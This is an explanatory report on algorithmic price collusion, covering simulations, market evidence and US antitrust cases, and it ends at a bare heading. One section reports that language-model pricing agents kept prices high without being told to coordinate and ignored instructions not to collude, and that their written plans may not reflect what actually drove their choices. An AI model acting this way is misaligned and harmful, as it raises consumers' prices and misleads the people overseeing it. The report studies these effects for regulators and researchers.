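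They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices, varying how patient the programs were. The profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with the bottleneck measure and −0.67 with the number of arrows leading directly into the resting point. Both signals were close to zero for impatient programs and stronger for patient ones. Among the patient pairs with a profit gain above 0.8, the typical bottleneck lay on the path back to the resting point from 223 of the 224 other price combinations.

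This is better suited than a regret audit to separating collusion from error, because it examines responses. Two programs that charge a high price whatever happens produce a graph with no bottleneck, so they look competitive. The graph also separates the faulty pair that den Boer and colleagues constructed from win-stay, lose-shift, the real scheme that the pair imitates. In the faulty pair, only one seller's price cut leads to the low-price state, while under win-stay, lose-shift a cut by either seller does.

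But the researchers checked their measures against profit, not against whether punishment deters price cuts. A program that responds to every disturbance with low prices, including a rival's price increase, will also produce a bottleneck. The graph omits profits, so it cannot show whether the cheater loses more during the low-price period than it gained from the cut. The method also misses grim trigger, because prices never return to the high level after a cut. Of the 28 equilibria with a competitive main outcome, 27 contained a hidden scheme of this kind, although learned programs rarely did. Eschenbaum and Meylahn write that "this screen is not a finding of collusion" and would use it to decide where to investigate more closely.

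Querying every combination also quickly becomes impractical. Five sellers, 15 prices and a memory of two periods would give about 577 billion combinations. Sampling only some of them might miss the responses that reveal the bottleneck.

### What the inputs and settings reveal

With the full code, an investigator could check whether a program uses rivals' prices. Harrington once suggested that in a simple simulated market, banning rules that respond to rivals' past prices would be enough to prevent collusion. Courthoud tested this by letting each program see only its own last price. Prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one program to cut its price, the rival did not react, but the program itself lowered its price again before returning to the old level.

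Courthoud calls this a reward-punishment scheme in which the program punishes itself, but it is more natural to call it a mistake. The rival's price never changed, so the program could have earned more in every period by continuing to undercut it.

An investigator may learn more from a pricing program's settings than from its inputs. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) examined which settings two competing designers would choose for their Q-learning programs. Each designer could pick from 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. The paper simulated all one million pairs, 40 times each, in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Only one pair was stable, meaning that neither designer could gain by changing its settings alone, and prices there were only slightly above the competitive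 level. In the most collusive pairs, the two sellers always had different settings, and at least one designer could have gained by changing its own.

On this evidence, if two firms chose settings that only make sense together, an investigator should look for an agreement between the people who chose them. Such settings would be much weaker evidence of an agreement if the firms had kept a vendor's defaults. The inference also depends on counting the profits lost while the programs learn, because firms that could avoid those losses by training the programs in a simulation might choose different settings.

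### Information that learning creates

One response to these difficulties is to forbid pricing programs from passing any useful information to each other, even through prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such a ban would also forbid good learning. Their proof starts with a learner that faces one set of conditions for 50 rounds and another for the next 50, and does not know when the conditions will change.

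| Payoff per round | Choice A | Choice B | Choice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 50 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Rounds 51 to 100 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A learner with no calibrated regret must pick A for the first 50 rounds, because the early conditions might have lasted forever. This earns it 25. After the change, it can stay with A for at most 25 more rounds, because if it stayed longer, it would have done better by replacing A with C throughout. It must spend at least the remaining 25 rounds on B. It therefore earns at least 25 in total, while no single choice would have earned more than zero over the 100 rounds. The learner did better because its choices came to track the conditions, and in that sense learning produced valuable information.

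The full proof replaces the changing conditions with a rival that is also learning. The theorem covers rivals that shift gradually towards better choices, as several standard algorithms do. It shows that every algorithm with low calibrated regret generates valuable information in at least one game, so a blanket ban on generating such information would catch some programs that only respond well to their market.

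The proof shows only that learning exchanges information in certain constructed games, which the researchers acknowledge may not be typical. In some price-setting games, common algorithms provably settle on the competitive price, and then a seller gains nothing from such information. The argument is also no defense for a vendor that pools confidential data from competing customers. Hartline, Wang and Zhang recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.

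### Pricing by language model

A large language model, a program trained to generate text, can also set prices. The firm instructs it in ordinary words, and the model can write down a plan before it chooses a price. An investigator may then be able to read something close to a manager's memo.

Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski (2025) started this research with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They put two agents running GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, multiplying sales by 100 so that the numbers looked more natural. They had first tested several models as monopolists, because they could learn little about competition from a model that cannot price well alone. In every period, each agent received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written earlier. These notes gave the model a memory it otherwise lacked. Each run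 lasted 300 periods, far fewer than the Q-learning programs had needed, and the researchers measured prices mainly over the last 50.

The agents priced above the competitive benchmark under two versions of their instructions, neither of which told them to coordinate. Both versions told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it not to take actions that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to explore, including with risky or aggressive prices, and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were higher with the first version. A lawyer reading that version would find no mention of competitors' prices or coordination.

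The language of the instructions can matter too. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, simulations of a two-seller market gave different results in English and Portuguese. An explicit ban on collusion may achieve very little. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested language models that compete by choosing quantities, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced the rule did. Instructions are therefore better evidence of what their writers wanted than of what the program will do. A firm that relies on "do not collude" in its prompt has shown good intentions, but an authority would still have to test the agent.

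### Different models in one market

Most of these experiments ran copies of one model against each other, but rival firms may buy from different vendors. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each allowed, and ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

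When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and none for GPT. Profits alone would be badly misleading about the GPT market, because the agents there were not competing. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where so many buyers left that profits fell.

Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. On average, mixed markets did not differ significantly from single-model markets, and adding Gemini, which opened at the highest price, made them more collusive. *Institutional AI* likewise found similar levels of collusion whether paired models came from the same provider or from different ones. Only Lee's market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Having two GPT agents among the four was enough to prevent prices from settling.

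*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion weakened when more agents competed or when different types of algorithm were paired. Three patient language-model agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices near the competitive level for all 1,000 periods of the experiment. Evidence of collusion in one market may therefore not apply to another, and a test of a firm's agent against a copy of itself is weak evidence of how it behaves with its actual rivals.

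### What a stated reason proves

Fish and colleagues' agents wrote notes that repeatedly raised concerns about starting a price war. The researchers analysed these notes, along with the agents' behaviour in situations that had not come up in the original runs, and concluded that the concerns helped to keep prices high. This evidence matters because an agent that holds its price to avoid a price war is close to the economist's definition of collusion. Harrington noted that nobody can look inside a manager's head, but these agents left at least some written notes to examine.

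The agents' writing may still mislead. Lee cites Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that language models can explain an answer without mentioning the feature of the question that produced it. Lee therefore treats the agents' plans as descriptions, not as evidence of mechanism. The text can also be defective. In Fish and colleagues' early trials in 2023, GPT-4 once tried to set its price to the letter C, and another time broke off a note about undercutting mid-sentence to write an invented error message.

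*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* goes further and describes outcomes as the only diagnostic currently feasible, which seems too pessimistic. An experimenter can give the same model the same price history many times, with and without the sentence about price wars, and compare the prices. If the prices differ, the sentence affected them, whatever led the model to write it. No one can test a manager's memo this way. The firm must have kept the exact model, instructions and notes, and the experimenter should also try deleting an unrelated sentence, since these models react to harmless changes in wording.

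Investigators can also compare an agent's stated plan with its behaviour. If an agent writes that it will match any price cut, they can cut a rival's price and check whether it does. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents that held prices up responded to a new cut only about one time in five once prices had settled. A threat carried out so rarely would not deter much, because a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while three rivals stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Any fear of a price war in such a market would be partly mistaken, so the high prices would result partly from error, even if every agent meant what it wrote about retaliation.

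Even a sincere and accurate plan has limited legal weight. An agent's note that it is trying to avoid a price war would show the same expectation that the European Court of Justice treated as innocent in the wood pulp case. The note would be evidence of an agreement if it recorded a message from a competitor, or if a manager had told the agent to rely on a rival's promise.

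## Market data and laboratory experiments

An investigator needs a seller's cooperation or a legal order to test the seller's program or read its notes. Economists who study real markets usually have neither. They see prices, and sometimes sales, and must infer from these which sellers use pricing software and how it has affected competition.

*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) lists the main obstacles to proving collusion from market data. Firms seldom disclose what software they use. They also choose when to adopt it, so a rise in margins after adoption may have another cause, such as the neighbourhood getting richer. Even proof that the software raised margins would not show that it colluded, because better demand forecasts also raise profits.

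A convincing study needs an adoption date for the pricing algorithm that is unrelated to local market conditions. It also needs estimates of cost and demand, to compare sellers' margins with the competitive benchmark, and a prediction that holds if sellers collude and fails if they price independently.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013 German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. They did not know which stations used pricing software, but trade publications reported that it became widely available in 2017. They therefore looked for sudden, lasting changes (structural breaks) in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival's price changes.

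Stations with a break in the first habit went from six price changes a day to nine, and those with a break in the third cut their reaction time from 64 minutes to 54. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if it had breaks in at least two habits within four weeks. By this measure, 3,323 stations, about 30%, were adopters, and over half of them adopted in the spring or summer of 2017.

Cost is unusually easy to observe in this market because it is mostly the wholesale price of petrol plus tax. The average margin was about 8 cents a litre. But stations that adopted the software were in denser areas and faced more competitors than typical stations. To account for this, the study examined whether a station's margins rose with the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted the software. A head office that promotes software nationwide is not reacting to conditions around one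 station, so such a rise is probably due to the software.

| Situation | Change in average margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|
| The only station in its postcode adopts | +0.3, indistinguishable from zero |
| A station with local competitors adopts | +0.9 |
| One of two stations in a postcode adopts | −0.8, indistinguishable from zero |
| Both stations in a postcode adopt | +3.2, or 38% |

If the software only improved forecasts, a station without competitors should benefit from it too. The evidence from these stations is weaker than it looks, because the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 0.9 cents. The difference between one station adopting and both adopting is much clearer, but it rests on about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, and the 95% confidence interval for the 3.2-cent estimate runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents.

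The result also depends on the brand method, since a simple comparison of margins before and after adoption showed almost no effect. If a brand made other changes to its pricing policy while promoting the software, the method would wrongly attribute their effects to the software. The team repeated the station-level analysis using local broadband quality instead of the brand's decisions and found a somewhat larger increase in margins.

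The estimated size of the effect has changed between versions of the study. In the first draft, circulated by Assad and her co-authors in 2020, margins rose by 28% when both stations in a two-station market adopted. Two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the version accepted for publication in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. That version identified adopters by four habits, including reactions to crude oil prices and to the weather, and found fewer of them, about 20% of stations. Margins rose by 15% on average, and by almost 40% where every station in a two- or three-station market adopted. The figure for the same markets was 30% in a webinar with Ershov hosted by MSI (2024). The pattern has held throughout, and in the final article Assad and colleagues report that margins in these small markets rise only if all stations adopt.

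The team suspects that the programs learned tacit collusion, partly because of when margins rose. In the 2020 version, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations adopted the programs, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after a year, though only the last figure was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that programs that simply failed to compete would have produced high margins at once, whereas the Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated took a long time to learn to collude.

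Once both stations had adopted the programs, each also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The team took this to mean that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival immediately cuts its price too.

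This is good evidence that software softened competition, but weaker evidence of why. A seller that cares only about today's profit also follows a rival's price cut. The delay is also consistent with spurious collusion, since programs that ignore each other's prices can drift towards higher prices as they gather data. However, the lack of any new response to price rises fits deterrence better than it fits the rules of the simulated programs, which punished rises as well as cuts. Nobody outside the companies knows which stations bought from the same vendor, and the researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any firm.

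### Higher prices from speed and from resets

Software can raise prices without learning anything. In a 2023 study, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Some retailers could change their prices within the hour, others only daily or weekly, and those that could change them fastest charged the least.

In the simulated market, a difference in speed raises prices. Suppose one seller sets its price once a week, while the other's software always charges whatever earns the most today, given that price. If the slow seller cuts its price, the fast one follows immediately, so the cut wins few customers. The slow seller therefore does best at about 1.65, with the fast one at 1.55, like the program retrained against a competing rival in the previous section. The fast seller benefits more, earning 0.300 against 0.237, and the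 profit gain is 0.40.

The fast seller maximises today's profit, and the slow one takes this into account. Neither is threatening the other or making a mistake. Using a model fitted to the market they studied, Brown and MacKay estimated that such differences in pricing speed raised average prices by about 5%, compared with a market where all retailers set prices at the same time.

Their model predicts the highest prices where sellers' technology differs most, but the German study found higher margins only where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues tested the prediction directly and found that a station's margin did not change when only its rival adopted. This was a fairly weak test, though, because adopters reacted only about ten minutes faster than before.

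Simple rules can also push prices up over time. Leon Musolff studied sellers on Amazon's marketplace whose software undercuts the cheapest rival by a small amount. Left alone, two such programs drive the price down to the floor their owners have set. Some sellers therefore programmed their software to raise the price at regular intervals, usually at night, and the rival's software follows to just below the new price.

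Suppose two sellers offer identical products that cost 1, and one buyer arrives every hour, willing to pay up to 2. Each seller's program undercuts the other by 0.10 but never goes below 1.10. When both charge 1.10, each earns 0.05 an hour on average. Now one seller raises its price to 2.00. It loses that hour's sale, the rival moves up to 1.90, and the two take turns undercutting each other until the rival is back at 1.10. Repeating this every ten hours raises the average price paid from 1.10 to 1.46. The seller that raises its price first earns 0.20 an hour, four times as much as before. Doing so at night, when there are few buyers, costs it even less.

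Musolff calls the outcome tacit collusion, but the rival in this example follows a fixed rule and never punishes anyone. The first seller profits from knowing that rule, as any independent seller would. Such rules are common. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* cites a survey in which 44% of the firms selling repricing tools relied on simpler methods such as fixed rules, while 27% of third-party tools were claimed to learn by themselves.

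### Rents and a formal test of joint pricing

American landlords can buy software that recommends a rent for each apartment. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, followed rents and occupancy in large apartment buildings across 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They collected adoption dates by hand from conference surveys, vendors' press releases and social media, which makes the dates better than the German ones. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings and all twenty of the largest management companies used pricing software. Two products dominated until late 2017, YieldStar from RealPage and Lease Rent Options (LRO) from the Rainmaker Group. RealPage, which is now at the centre of American litigation over rents, then bought LRO.

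The software could have raised rents by helping landlords respond to the market or by pricing their buildings jointly. Only the first would lead to lower rents in a recession. During 2008–2010, buildings that used the software charged less than similar buildings without it and filled more apartments. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. The software was therefore at least partly helping landlords respond to the market, as its vendors advertised.

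Where more of the surrounding buildings used the same product, adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. This suggests coordination, because better responses to demand should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Nearby buildings using the rival product had no significant effect. But higher costs in certain neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim ran a formal test.

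The test relies on the fact that each theory of pricing implies a particular cost once you know how readily tenants leave when rents rise. Suppose two sellers in the simulated market each charge 1.925, but you cannot see their costs. Their cost must be 1.00 if they price jointly and about 1.53 if they price independently.

Now suppose a third building opens that neither seller controls. The option of going elsewhere then counts for 2 instead of 1 in the demand formula, and the two sellers' prices fall to 1.80. Under joint pricing, the implied cost is still 1.00. Under independent pricing, it must have dropped to 1.42 when the new building opened. Joint pricing fits better because the new building does not change what it costs to run the other two sellers' buildings.

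Calder-Wang and Kim made this kind of comparison for ten cities from 2009 to 2019. In their model each landlord maximises

own profit + τ × profits of other landlords using the same software,

where τ is 0 for independent pricing and 1 for joint pricing. Before RealPage bought LRO, the test favoured joint pricing among users of YieldStar and also among users of LRO, and it found no significant coordination between the two groups. For the merged company the result was inconclusive, which the researchers attribute to RealPage's continuing to run the products separately.

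The paper estimates that joint pricing cost $25 per apartment per month in 2019. That comes to about $1.3 billion a year for the 4.2 million apartments that use the software, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It estimated the cost at $70 a month and $3.8 billion for 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing charity NLIHC. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) bases the estimate on two figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work. A building loses 4.79% of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but only 1.93% if rents rise by 1% generally. The council assumed that a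 landlord's loss falls linearly from 4.79% to 1.93% as the share of apartments using the software grows.

If a quarter of apartments use the pricing algorithm, the figure is 4.08%, the profit-maximising margin rises from 21% to 25%, and rents rise by about 5%. In the 2026 version of the study, the two figures are 3.26% and 1.30%, and the same formula would give a rent increase of more than 8%. Estimates of harm therefore depend heavily on the demand estimates behind them.

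Limited capacity may explain the smaller estimate. In an article published by PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol point out that a nearly full building cannot take in many tenants who leave a neighbouring one. Each landlord then gains little from the others competing less, so even full coordination would raise rents only slightly. On this account, a small effect on rents does not show that the landlords were pricing independently.

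The conduct test compares two models, and the better one can still be wrong. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, note that pooling data can change prices even when every landlord competes. They propose calculating the full range of costs that would explain the rents under any pattern of shared information. Only if costs fell outside that range would a punishment scheme be needed to explain the rents. A vendor can also set joint prices for its customers without any of them fearing retaliation, so even a clear finding of joint pricing would not establish collusion in the economic sense. Calder-Wang and Kim say that they neither detect the "act" of coordination nor assess its legality.

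| Study | Cost and demand | Adoption unrelated to local conditions | Prediction that separates collusion from independent pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues | Cost nearly observed, no sales figures | Brand's other stations, with adoption inferred from prices | Partial: delayed rise in margins and faster matching of cuts |
| Brown and MacKay | Estimated with a model | No, retailers chose their own speed | Yes, and it favours independent pricing |
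| Musolff | Needed to measure the harm, but not to see the resets | Not needed to see the resets | No, since independent sellers would also reset |
| Calder-Wang and Kim | Demand estimated, cost inferred | Manager's exposure to the software in other cities | Joint against independent pricing, without a test for punishment |

### When rivals buy the same software

A court hearing a case about shared software has to decide whether the rivals agreed to adopt it. Harrington proposed an economic test in 2025 that compares what to expect if each firm adopted a third party's algorithm independently with what to expect if the firms had agreed to adopt it.

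The simulated market shows why the two should differ. Suppose a vendor offers a program that charges 1.925 for every seller that uses it. If both sellers use it, each earns 0.338. But a seller that expects its rival to use the program can earn 0.412 by declining it and charging 1.66. A firm deciding alone would therefore reject this program, although it would accept one that finds the firm's own best price. Sellers that adopt the joint-pricing program anyway are probably relying on each other to do the same, so adopting it is a stronger plus factor than high prices alone.

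An economist applying this reasoning has to find out which kind of program the vendor sold. A program that serves each customer separately may charge more when neighbours adopt it, but only because demand for that customer's building has risen. A program that prices jointly charges more and leaves more apartments empty. To tell the two apart, the economist needs prices and sales for both adopters and non-adopters, each firm's vendor and starting date, and a measure of changes in cost and demand. Calder-Wang and Kim had most of these data, and they suggest that a positive result from a test like theirs could justify an investigation or count as a plus factor.

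The inference is weaker if a vendor sells forecasts and joint prices as one product. If the forecasts are worth more than 0.074 per period to a seller, the seller earns more by adopting the program than by declining it, even though the program overprices, and it needs no understanding with its rival. A negative result would not clear the firms either, because a price agreement is illegal even if it fails.

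### People and programs in the laboratory

You can learn little about collusion by comparing sellers with and without pricing software unless you know what the sellers without it were doing, because people can collude too. In the experiments for *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Tobias Werner put people and Q-learning programs in the same market to measure how well people collude tacitly.

Two or three sellers offered an identical product that cost nothing to make. Sixty simulated buyers would each pay up to 4 and bought from the cheapest seller. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive benchmark was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. The 313 participants, from a university subject pool in Düsseldorf, could not communicate. They played three games, each against new people, and each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round. The programs had trained against each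 other beforehand and no longer learned.

| Programs in the market | Average price, two sellers | Average price, three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | | 2.26 |

People colluded substantially without software, and more so as they gained experience. In markets with two people, the average price rose from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third, about 60% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With three people, it rose from 1.57 to 2.40, matching the result for three programs. Pairs of programs still charged much more than pairs of people.

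Departing from the high price was not profitable in 81% of the two-program runs and 63% of those with three, so the programs' high prices were mostly not mistakes. But Werner chose the settings of the programs in the table because they had produced a profitable rule that was hard to exploit. Across all the settings he tried, 53% of the three-program markets settled on always charging the competitive price. Firms that chose their settings less carefully might see far less collusion.

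In the two-seller market, replacing one person with a program did not significantly change prices. This resembles the German result, where margins rose only once both stations had adopted algorithms. The experiment also suggests why the first adopter might see no effect. The program followed win-stay, lose-shift, so it went back to 4 after any round in which both sellers had charged 1. By the last game, an estimated 61% of participants always cooperated with it, while 29% had learned to exploit it by charging 1 until it returned to 4, then charging 3 and taking every buyer.

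With two sellers, this strategy earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the steady 120 from cooperating. Against two programs, it earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, which is more than the steady 80 from cooperating. Yet only 29% of participants used it against two programs, and 48% kept cooperating. A program's high prices may therefore last longer against real people than against a rival that works out its best response.

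In three-seller markets, a single program lowered the average price from 1.86 to 1.32 because the two people had to work out how to cooperate with it at the same time and mostly failed. In an earlier three-seller experiment by Normann and Sternberg, one program raised prices above the level that three people reached. It used tit-for-tat, a simpler rule that copies what rivals last did. Telling participants whether they faced a computer made no difference.

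These markets had one product, six prices and no changes in cost or demand, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size. They suggest that a study of adoption measures how much software adds to any tacit collusion people had already reached. If petrol station managers were already holding prices up, a 38% rise in margins would understate how far prices were above the competitive benchmark after adoption. Experienced sellers might also gain little from software that would help newcomers collude. In earlier experiments, people rarely sustained high prices in markets with four or more sellers, and Werner did not test markets of that size.

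## Communication and shared data in the United States cases

The people in Werner's laboratory markets could not talk to each other, so their high prices would have been lawful in the United States. Plaintiffs who sue over pricing software therefore look for evidence that the sellers communicated directly, or they may argue that the sellers communicated through a vendor that collected their confidential data. Judges have found cases much easier to decide when the sellers talked to each other than when they only bought the same software.

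### An agreement first, then the code

In April 2015 David Topkins, an executive at a Californian company that sold posters and framed art, agreed to plead guilty to price fixing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015) lists the facts prosecutors would have proved at trial. From about September 2013 to January 2014, Topkins discussed prices with people at rival firms, and they agreed to fix the prices of certain posters on Amazon Marketplace, the part of Amazon's site where other companies sell. They then agreed to use particular pricing algorithms so their prices would move together. According to the department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, the conspirators also wrote code instructing their software to follow the agreement.

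Both sides put the affected sales at $575,000, and prosecutors recommended the minimum fine of $20,000. Trod Ltd., a British retailer, later admitted its part in fixing poster prices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Online Retailer Pleads Guilty for Fixing Prices of Wall Posters*.

To convict Topkins at trial, prosecutors would have had to prove that a conspiracy existed, that he knowingly joined it, and that it affected interstate trade. They would not have needed evidence of how high the prices were or how the software reacted to a price cut. The algorithms carried out an agreement that was already a crime before anyone ran the code. In Harrington's example of the two booksellers, by contrast, the managers made no agreement, and the programs alone coordinated prices.

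### Hubs, spokes and rims

Most American cases about pricing software fall between these two. Rival sellers buy the same vendor's program, and nobody has found a promise between them. Plaintiffs usually call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the sellers are spokes connected to it by contract, and an agreement among the sellers is the rim.

Whether there is a rim determines what the plaintiff has to prove. If there is one, the sellers have fixed prices with competitors, which is illegal per se, so the plaintiff need not prove any effect on the market. Without a rim, the vendor only has separate contracts with its customers. If those contracts restrain trade at all, courts usually judge them under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition in a particular market against the benefits.

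Sellers can form a rim, an agreement among themselves, without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager of cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement, partly because each distributor risked losing business if it complied and the others did not. A plaintiff in a software case similarly needs a reason to think that each seller signed up, or followed the program's advice, because it expected its rivals to do the same. The imaginary program that sets a price of 1.925 for every customer would provide such a reason, since a seller deciding alone would turn it down.

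### Las Vegas: licences without a rim

The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) concerned five hotel groups on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed pricing software from Cendyn. The software recommended a price for each room at least once a day. Guests alleged that the hotels had adopted it one by one over about a decade, starting in 2004, and that Cendyn advertised that its customers accepted 90% of the recommendations.

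The guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice. They also claimed that the separate licences, taken together, had raised room prices, even if the hotels had not agreed on anything. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed both claims in two orders, which Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims* (2025) summarises. The U.S. Department of Justice backed the guests' appeal in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2024). But the guests then abandoned their appeal on the first claim, so the Ninth Circuit considered only the licences and never decided whether the guests had alleged an agreement among the hotels.

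In August 2025 the judges affirmed the dismissal. They saw each licence as an ordinary sales contract, under which the hotel paid and Cendyn supplied software. No licence told a hotel what to charge or stopped it from using another tool. Judge Carlos Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels buy the same study and learn that gamblers like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out, but they still compete for guests. He added that a higher price is not anticompetitive by itself. It can result from an agreement that harms competition, but the plaintiff has to identify that agreement.

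Bea's comparison with market research works if the vendor looks for each hotel's own best price. It fails if the vendor chooses prices that maximise the hotels' joint profit, because no market research firm sells that service. The Las Vegas guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, which would be the first step towards maximising joint profit.

The judges wrote in footnotes that their analysis might change if a vendor shared competitors' confidential information, and that hotels free to reject a recommendation could still break the law by agreeing to follow it. The second point had a precedent from 1960, when the same court upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association for circulating a price list. The dealers did not have to charge the listed prices, but they had agreed to use the list as their starting point. The judges also left open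 whether a seller restrains trade by handing a vendor the final decision on its prices.

The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Law360's docket page, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al* (2024). The Supreme Court refused to review it in April 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Justices Won't Review Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Pricing Suit*), which does not mean the Court endorsed the ruling.

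### Atlantic City: the same software, a fuller complaint

Guests of the Atlantic City casino hotels sued over the same Cendyn products. Judge Karen Williams of the District of New Jersey dismissed their complaint in September 2024 for much the same reasons as the judge in Nevada. She gave three main ones:

- The hotels had signed up over a period of fourteen years, so their conduct was not parallel.
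- The guests had not alleged that Cendyn "pooled or otherwise commingled" the hotels' data.
- The hotels kept the authority to set their own prices.

The district judge concluded that the alleged conspiracy "lacks a rim". On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed her decision. The appeals judges had to accept the guests' allegations as true, and the guests have not yet had to prove them.

Judge Theodore McKee wrote that the guests dated the conspiracy from mid-2018, when every hotel was using the software and prices began to move together, rather than from when the hotels bought it. This answers the objection about timing, but it also leaves the guests with less evidence. A hotel that signed up in 2004 cannot have been counting on rivals that joined ten years later, so its decision to adopt the software is not evidence of a common plan. The guests have to infer that plan from how the hotels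 used the software afterwards.

The Third Circuit judges read the complaint's claims about data quite differently from Williams. As they understood it, each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current room prices and occupancy, and the algorithm combined these with competitors' data to recommend rates several times a day. Each hotel allegedly knew that its rivals were doing this, and that the rivals knew it too. Williams had wanted more detail on how the algorithm exchanged the information. The Third Circuit thought this unreasonable before discovery, since outsiders cannot describe how proprietary software works. The judges stressed that they were making no finding about how the algorithm actually works.

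Everyone accepted that the hotels could override a recommendation, but the guests alleged that Cendyn made this difficult. They said it reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances", that only certain staff could make them, and that the company scored each hotel on how often it did so. The guests also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations, the same figure as in Las Vegas. McKee thought this rate supported an inference of agreement, whereas Bea had observed that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or finds it convenient. Bea's reading of the rate alone seems better, because a hotel would probably follow good advice 90% of the time even if no rival used the same adviser. The alleged scoring system is stronger evidence of agreement, because a vendor selling independent advice has less reason to discourage customers from rejecting it.

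The guests also relied on what Cendyn had told its customers. In a trade publication in May 2020, a former vice president encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. That comment came almost two years after the alleged conspiracy began, during a pandemic that had emptied hotels, and any consultant might have made it. Two other allegations are stronger. Cendyn allegedly led discussions on avoiding price wars with the hotels' staff present. It also allegedly told the hotels that if they all adopted the platform, each would benefit from the others' private data and charge much more than it could by setting prices on its own. Like the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, that sales pitch invites each recipient to act because the others will.

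### Reading the prices and occupancy

The guests cited an 8% fall in occupancy and a 22% rise in room revenue between 2017 and 2019. They also said that by 2019 the average daily rate had risen by about $15 at the Bally's hotel and about $60 at the Tropicana, and that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Consumer prices overall rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, which accounts for more than half of the later increase. One defendant, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018, so if the hotels' combined revenue includes it, part of the 22% is the new hotel's revenue. Its opening would also have drawn guests away from the older hotels and lowered their occupancy, though a new competitor should push rates down, not up. The Hard Rock used the same software as the others, but its prices showed no clear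 trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

The judges held that the hotels' simultaneous use of the software and their parallel movements in price and occupancy were together enough to count as parallel conduct. They repeated the rule that parallel conduct alone is not enough to show an agreement, and considered the additional evidence, known as plus factors. The hotels had a motive, because the 2008 recession had left them with heavy debts and weak cash flow. They had allegedly acted against their own interest by not cutting rates, exchanged private data, met at industry events, and abandoned a long-standing practice of offering cheap rooms to attract gamblers.

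### Whether only collusion explains the refusal to cut rates

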